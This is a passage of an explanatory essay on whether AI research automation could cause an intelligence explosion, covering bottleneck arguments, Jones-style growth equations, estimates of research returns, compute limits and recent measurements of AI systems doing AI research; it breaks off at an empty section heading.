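Even an unlimited number of researchers might spend much of their time waiting for steps that can't be sped up. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

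Imagine a research project that takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for an experiment. If thinking and programming took no time, the project would still take 10 days. In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time that can speed up | That share runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
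|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the middle row, making the researchers 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster less than doubles the speed of the project. The gain depends on the share of time the accelerated steps take, not the number of steps, so a project with nine quick steps and one slow one might gain almost nothing from speeding up the nine.

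Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software might already be close to the best possible performance, and for some tasks it is. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how quickly a program can sort a list by comparing its items, and standard methods come close to it. But nobody has a comparable proof for how efficiently a machine can learn, so we don't know how much more efficient learning could become.

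In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that smart agents work around bottlenecks and often succeed. He notes that the world economy kept growing when it might have run out of wheat in 1200. The formula for the speed-up assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, but researchers who think very quickly would have a strong reason to choose smaller experiments, and Yudkowsky expects them to. He guesses that thinking a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times faster, which implies that only about 2% of the work could not be sped up. This seems optimistic if the work includes training leading models, which can take months, but it is more plausible for research that small experiments can settle.

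A permanent bottleneck would rule out hyperbolic growth, because the rate of progress could not keep rising, but progress could still become ten times faster and stay that way. That would probably meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

### Does more computing power bring more intelligence?

Artificial researchers could also get more computing power, which has often worked before. Thorstad's evidence that this brings disappointing returns comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of the computing power used for five tasks and how well the programs performed, then estimated how much a tenfold increase in computing power improved performance.

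| Task | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo rating scale | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 |
| Forecasting temperature three days ahead | Average error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP's offshore exploration) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 33 |

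In each case, performance rises by a fixed amount when computing power rises by a fixed multiple. Going from 10 to 100 computers therefore helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in computing power gives only linear growth in intelligence.

The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract the computing power for only five models. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. The BP figure also leaves out the long-term trend of drilling getting harder. The weather results are much firmer, with computing power accounting for 73% to 94% of the variation in accuracy.

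The choice of scale matters here too. A forecasting error can't fall below zero and a protein score can't rise above 100, so exponential improvement on those scales could never last. On the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 242 means about four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore roughly quadruples a chess program's odds against its earlier version. Thompson and colleagues also found that chess programs had gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, so the odds had been growing exponentially, doubling about every three years.

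Thorstad invites supporters to name a plausible measure of intelligence that keeps growing exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess may qualify. He is right that the gain is less than proportional, since ten times the computing power brings only four times the odds. But in percentage terms the odds grow about 60% as fast as computing power, without levelling off. A relationship like this would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether the ability to design AI grows like Elo ratings, like the odds of winning, or like neither.

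Chess programs also improved, along with computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Better programs replaced a great deal of hardware in this case, and artificial researchers would be looking for better programs as well as more hardware.

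### Walsh's fast-thinking dog

Walsh doubts that faster thinking would help as much as supporters of the singularity hypothesis suppose. He adapts Vinge's example of the dog and says that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. People need years of experience and training to become intelligent, and a higher clock speed may not replace them. In a later book, extracted on Scroll.in, he adds that the dog has no complex language.

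Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tested whether a dog with a faster brain could learn chess. He argues that a dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one, and that thousands of years of training might be enough for it to play a decent game. He adds that an Intel 286, a computer chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The chip is not much like the dog, because speech recognition programs already exist, while nobody knows a way of thinking that would let a dog play chess.

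The dog in Walsh's argument, like the one in Vinge's, is a poor model for a human-level machine, which can already do research. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers Walsh with Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial mind might think up to a million times faster than a human. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 32 seconds. Even if the machine never had an idea that no human could have, it could arrive at the ideas of future human researchers much sooner, except where it had to wait for experiments.

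Walsh also objects that there is nothing special about human intelligence, so we have no reason to expect a tipping point there. Yampolskiy responds with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can calculate exactly what a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory can. This is a poor answer, since ordinary computers have had that generality for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. A more practical answer is that human researchers currently do the work of improving AI, so the level at which machines can replace them matters even if it is nothing special in nature.

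Walsh gives more weight to the difference between doing a task and improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech and images, mainly through larger networks and more data. But a program that recognized speech better did nothing to improve deep learning, and people had to develop better algorithms. Walsh sees the same pattern in humans. We find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general, and raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago.

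Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He replies with Good's argument about a machine that is better than humans at everything. Whether a human-level machine could improve AI depends on what "human-level" means. A speech recognizer can't design a better speech recognizer, but a machine that can do everything an AI researcher does can work on better AI. Walsh's objection then becomes one about speed. Human researchers have found learning algorithms hard to improve, and a machine no better than they are would have the same difficulty. Such machines would make faster progress only if they outnumbered human researchers or thought faster.

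### Environment and culture

Chollet thinks that our environment, not our brains, currently limits what we can do. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. The MIRI reply quotes his example of a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. He also points to children who grow up without human contact and never acquire normal human abilities.

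Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees applies here too. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than them. The two species share about 95% of their genetic material, so a fairly small biological difference led to an enormous difference in ability. This is good evidence that large gains above an existing level of intelligence are possible.

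The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is stronger evidence that a better brain brings gains than that those gains come quickly. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but it took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to build a rocket. The two examples are compatible, because humans needed both a better brain than a chimpanzee's and more accumulated knowledge than the first humans had. A human-level machine would start with both, so Chollet's prehistoric genius is a poor model for it. The environment could still slow the machine down when it needed knowledge nobody had yet collected.

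Chollet's more theoretical argument against general intelligence relies on the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of those problems, so a method can be very general in practice without beating chance in every imaginable universe. For example, if a coin has come up heads a million times in a row, another head is a good bet, even though just as many possible sequences continue with tails.

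Chollet's best evidence for a slowdown may be the history of science. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has been improving at a linear rate for decades. Progress has stayed roughly constant even though scientists have better tools and more knowledge than their predecessors. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a unified machine. He also objects that world economic output has grown exponentially, contrary to Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems don't grow that way. Bureaucracy may be part of the explanation, but it seems unlikely to account for an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, where companies compete fiercely to be first.

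### How far away are the limits?

As in McDermott's objection to Chalmers, improvement can also continue forever without getting far. In Walsh's version, each gain is half as large as the last, so a machine that first improves by half never passes twice its starting level. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling, and gives the harmonic series as an example:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

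This sum grows past any number, but very slowly. A machine that started at 1 and improved by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 would need more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as intelligent. At one generation a day, that is about 34 years. Yampolskiy's example shows that diminishing returns need not set an upper limit, but growth this slow would not be an explosion.

Physics sets upper limits on progress, and Thorstad describes how Moore's law is running into several limits at once. Packing more transistors into the same space requires more energy and risks overheating the chip, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He expects any other way of improving AI to meet similar limits eventually. Engineers may find ways around some of them, but progress would probably slow while they looked.

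Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" to describe the argument that AI is safe because it has physical limits. He points out that a supernova's heat is also finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect someone standing next to one. The human brain is some evidence that the physical limits are far away. It runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's computers may be far less efficient than the brain at the same work, but human-level intelligence on about 20 watts is clearly physically possible.

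Walsh also argues that mathematics limits what machines can do. Some problems are impossible for any computer, and the difficulty of others grows faster than computers improve, as Lighthill said of chess. But clever methods can often avoid checking every possibility. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, which have far too many possible orders for any computer to check. Walsh accepts that such methods often work, although for some problems even an approximate answer is too hard to compute. Yampolskiy replies that a machine doesn't have to solve impossible problems to be far more intelligent than people.

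There might also be undiscovered limits on intelligence. Walsh compares them to Dunbar's number, which is the number of stable relationships a person can maintain. It is estimated from primate brain sizes to be about 100 to 250. He sees no reason to think humans are close to such a limit on intelligence, but also little reason to think it must be far above us. If it were at twice the human level, the singularity hypothesis would be false, because no machine could become vastly more intelligent than a person. A company could still run millions of machines at that level, and they might get through decades of human research in a few years.

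## Growth models and the estimates put into them

A company with human-level AI could put a very large number of artificial researchers to work, but each further improvement would probably be harder to find than the last. To weigh these effects against each other, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI software it is

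A′ = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of software, which covers algorithms, training data, code and everything else that improves AI except more or better chips. A′ is how fast A is rising, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.7, they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a staff of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. With β = 1, the same staff would add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

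If we divide both sides by A, we get growth as a percentage:

A′/A = c · E^λ / A^β

More research labour raises this percentage. Better software lowers it, since the easier improvements have gone. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E depends on the software itself, because programs that need half as much computing power let a company run twice as many artificial researchers. E is then proportional to A, and

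A′/A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. In steady growth, r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, each doubling of effort yields 1.4 doublings of quality, and the better software supplies more than enough labour for the next doubling of effort.

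### Three worked cases

Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months, and β = 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ (and r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 1 year | 10 years |
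| 1.4 | 0.76 times as long | 1 month | 3 years 10 months |

In the bottom row the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time:

12 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + …) = 12/(1 − 0.76) = 50 months

The first ten doublings take up about 46 of those months, and the formula packs all the rest into the last three or so.

Progress continues when r is below 1, although authors often say it "fizzles out". In the top row, software becomes about a thousand times better in 30 years. A human staff of fixed size would need 1,023 years for the same gain, because with β = 1 it adds the same amount every year. Real research staffs have grown quickly, so this comparison overstates the advantage of automated research. It still shows that automated research could matter even if r were 0.7, which would rule out runaway growth.

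The derivation above covers the number of researchers but not how clever they are. For this reason, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the artificial researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to more capable systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which they call potentially questionable. Nobody has measured how many ordinary researchers are equivalent to one who is twice as able.

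### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

The 1960 model of world population is a warning about fitting hyperbolas to the past. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in the journal *Science*, based on estimates covering about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in November 2026, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November.

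| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The formula's estimate for 1975 was too low. Its estimate for 2000, forty years after publication, was only about 12% too high, but the formula became useless within the next two decades.

The curve had a sensible mechanism behind it. Ord cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. This loop broke because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced a larger population (in the notation of the AI model, E stopped rising with A).

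A loop of artificial researchers wouldn't break for that reason, but the same link could fail in other ways. For example, better software might stop yielding more useful research labour if the extra copies had no chips left to test their ideas on. A good fit to past data can't rule this out, because the link held throughout the period the data cover.

Like Solomonoff and Sandberg, Ord thinks something would probably stop the process before the critical date. He argues that a hyperbolic model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the rise, as von Foerster's formula did for a while. In practice, it is hard to know in advance how much of the curve to trust.

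### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

The prediction of infinite growth comes partly from the choice of equation. In the automated loop, A′ is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, which corresponds to φ in Sandberg's equation. (Ord calls this exponent r, but here r means λ/β.) With a power law like this, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

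Ord shows that other equations fill the gap. One of them is

A′ = A · log A

Double-exponential growth could arise if A is the number of artificial researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues it has. If A starts at 2 and we measure time in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is much faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date. Observers could easily mistake such growth for a hyperbola. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth rate would be climbing steadily, but a curve that continued this way would never reach infinity.

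The range of such cases gets much wider once we allow for generation time, the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build. In a differential equation, improvement is continuous, so a gain immediately starts to produce further gains, but a new model contributes nothing until its training is finished.

Under the continuous equation A′ = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. There are finitely many generations before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so a fixed generation time rules out infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements are. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum above zero.

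The formula reaches infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation is enough, as in the old thought experiment about computing speed. Shrinking it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length is too slow, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit. If the generations shrink quickly enough, the gain from each hardly matters, and even a machine that added 1 to its score each time would reach infinity.

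Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that alone probably wouldn't improve it much. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to yield gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He sketches a scenario where automation shortens generation times for a while, making growth faster than exponential. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than today's, and eventually levels off near some limit.

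This is a good argument against the literal infinity, but it does little to rule out very fast progress. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a decade of progress would take a year. Ord himself thinks that could be dangerously fast.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also builds a delay into a model of the loop. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to compare how much an improvement in AI adds to later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, much as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. In the basic model, more money or computing power speeds up research without changing this number, so fast progress is poor evidence that the number has passed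 1.

The delay sets a speed limit here too. As research gets faster, the rate at which a small improvement's effect grows approaches

ln(reproduction number) / length of the development cycle

With a reproduction number of 1.4 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least a year to double, however many researchers there are. Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. For example, two similar companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and another 0.4 from what they learn from each other. The number for the pair is 1.1, so a study of either company alone would miss the explosion. The numbers in this example are invented, and measuring the real ones would require following the effects of particular improvements through several generations of AI.

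### Estimates of r

In a 2025 post for the research organization Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three kinds of AI research. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly algorithms came to need less computing power for the same result, and research effort by the number of papers published in each field. (Chan and colleagues instead describe the measure of effort as the number of different authors.) The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

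Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a similar estimate for computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published one for computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli (2026) collects most of these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Who estimated it | Central estimate of r | Range |
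|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The ranges leave out much of the uncertainty because they assume that the data and the equation are correct.

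Paper counts are a rough measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models rely heavily on research from outside language modelling. Residual connections, for instance, which help very deep networks to train, came from computer vision. If those other fields grew more slowly than language research, the true research effort grew more slowly than the count of papers, and r should be higher. They also had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

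As a check, they tried a different measure based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. During that time, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field as a whole roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of research spending, then

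r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

A reasonable change in how we measure research effort therefore moves the estimate for language models from nearly 2 to just below 1. This measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from academic research, which is the opposite of the gap in the paper count.

Chan and colleagues describe another possible bias. Computing power for AI grew very quickly throughout the period behind these estimates, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Part of the apparent return on research may therefore be a return on more chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips would hardly grow, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

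They also give reasons why r might be higher. Most estimates leave out progress made after the main stage of training, as well as better software for using a finished model. More capable researchers might be worth more than their numbers imply. Some of these errors make the estimates too high and others make them too low, but nobody knows how large they are, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

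### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way. The calculation goes like this:

1. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
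3. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9.
4. At today's pace, one doubling of software efficiency takes about 4.5 months.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At the end of those 17 months, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The same formula reaches infinity only about two months later, so the calculation covers most of the time before that point. Its starting assumption is cautious in that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, although full automation would supply far more researchers than the companies now employ. If we took λ = 1.4 literally, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day.

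That number shows a weakness in the equation, which has no limit on how much research can happen at once. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort and technology grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

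A λ above 1 is questionable. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict it to 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Lowering λ to 1 has only a modest effect on the result. With the same r, but λ set to 1 and β to 0.72, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The time needed to train each new model is a more serious problem. By the end of the calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If each doubling needed a new three-month training run, progress could reach only one and a half times today's pace. Sustaining ten times today's pace would require each three-month run to produce a model about a hundred times better than the last. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after its main training, or that better methods could shorten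 the training itself, but they add that nobody knows how far either approach could go.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers with a new idea usually have to train models to test it, and a fixed stock of chips allows only so many tests. The basic equation ignores this. Ho and Whitfill consider what happens if labour and computing power combine in this way:

research input = labour^(1/3) × computing power^(2/3)

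Extra researchers always help, but if they share the same chips, it takes eight times as many to double the research input. This cuts r by two-thirds and puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. If we make only this change to the 17-month calculation, a thousandfold improvement in software takes about 35 years instead of 18 months.

The answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, labour and computing power work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At 1, they combine as in Ho and Whitfill's formula. Well above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of chips fairly easily, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully.

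Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used in research, which makes an explosion look possible, but −0.10 when they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest models. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the standard error was 0.18, so the second result is compatible with zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding artificial researchers without more chips would soon achieve nothing extra.

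The disagreement is over whether small experiments can show what will work in large training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in that case, because the runs that researchers need to imitate would grow as fast as the compute needed for a given experiment fell. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which supports relying on small experiments. But a technique that works in a small model may do nothing in a large one, and the existing data don't establish how often this happens.

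Even a real bottleneck may leave room for a large acceleration. The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, and it could get no faster without more chips. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing power start out equally important, the ceiling falls to 4 times the original speed at an elasticity of 0.67, and to twice the original speed at 0.5.

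A commenter on the post argued that such ceilings are too low, because the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed enormously and neither has yet become a hard limit. The post's author found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less persuasive if what counts is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's results also depend on whether such experiments are what counts.

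Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of old data. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each group discovered. It could also test whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones, although few organizations could afford the large models. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better data, since a large share would make an explosion driven by algorithms less likely. The equation also leaves out data as an input. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Models can generate training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how well this works in other fields.

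### Tasks that only people can do

So far we have assumed that AI does all the research. If people still had to do some of it, their part could delay the rest. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examine this problem in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their model includes several areas of research, and better software can speed up hardware research and vice versa. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, under certain conditions, automated research labour grows to infinity in finite time even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The main requirement is that automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. A bottleneck therefore need not prevent explosive growth, but Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

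Tadepalli asks a similar question about software alone. He objects that the standard equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one excellent one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. His own model separates improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

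An intelligence explosion requires both the capability and the efficiency of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the automated tasks, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, it spreads the same computing power over more of them, so the number of artificial researchers never grows. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but growth can still run away if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

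Each condition has its own version of r, and an explosion happens only if both are above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The returns for capability are harder to estimate because no published figure for the share of tasks that AI can do suits this calculation. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After allowing for how much the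 remaining human tasks slow the research, he estimates the returns for capability at about 3.5.

Much of this is based on little evidence. The 60% figure depends on the lengths of only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour instead, the returns for capability fall from about 3.5 to about 1.4. That is still above 1, so the conclusion about capability holds, though a smaller additional error could now overturn it. A bigger limitation is that experiments use no computing power in the model, so it can't be used to assess the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

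To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli randomly drew values for all the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges he chose and on data from a period when people did most of the research. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws.

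The weak condition also has the least agreement about its data. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency is improving, and each would give a different result on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Growth in efficiency per year | r for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train a language model of fixed quality | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
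| Computing power to train an image recognizer of fixed quality | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate for the cost of running a model is the most relevant to the argument, because that cost determines how many artificial researchers a company can afford. But the estimate covers only open models over about a year and a half. Raw prices have fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and spending more on training to save money later. The estimate in the bottom row is low because it leaves out improvements that work only in larger models. A software-driven explosion would have to happen without more chips, which might make those improvements hard to find.

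Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove about 45% of the uncertainty over whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

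## AI systems doing AI research

The estimates used in growth models come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do a substantial part of it, so researchers can look directly for a feedback loop in which AI helps people build better AI. Showing that this loop exists is fairly easy. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to keep progress accelerating, which is much harder to measure.

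### Trials with software developers

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial of AI help in programming. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

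Randomization makes this better evidence than most, but it covers only 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they already understood. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that estimates of how much AI helped with engineering at that time varied and were not conclusively above zero.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes a follow-up trial of how AI affects developers' speed. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. By then many developers were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helped most.

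The developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be cautious about later evidence, since much of it consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In a 2026 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but nobody has checked those answers against a trial.

### Tasks with a fixed goal

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a small research task that Anthropic gives every new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times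 as fast.

The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs. But every model started from the same code, so the comparison between models is fair and gives good evidence that newer models are much better at this kind of work than models from a year earlier. The comparison with people is weaker because there is no figure for what a researcher could achieve given several weeks.

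Real training code also has less room for improvement. If a company's code already gets half of the theoretical performance out of its chips, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

Models do worse when they have to find out what has gone wrong. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

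Anthropic tested whether Claude can decide what to try next in research. It took 129 points in real research sessions from early 2026 where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which saw how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

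Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when its researchers had made mistakes, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although it depends on one Claude model judging another well.

### Whole research projects

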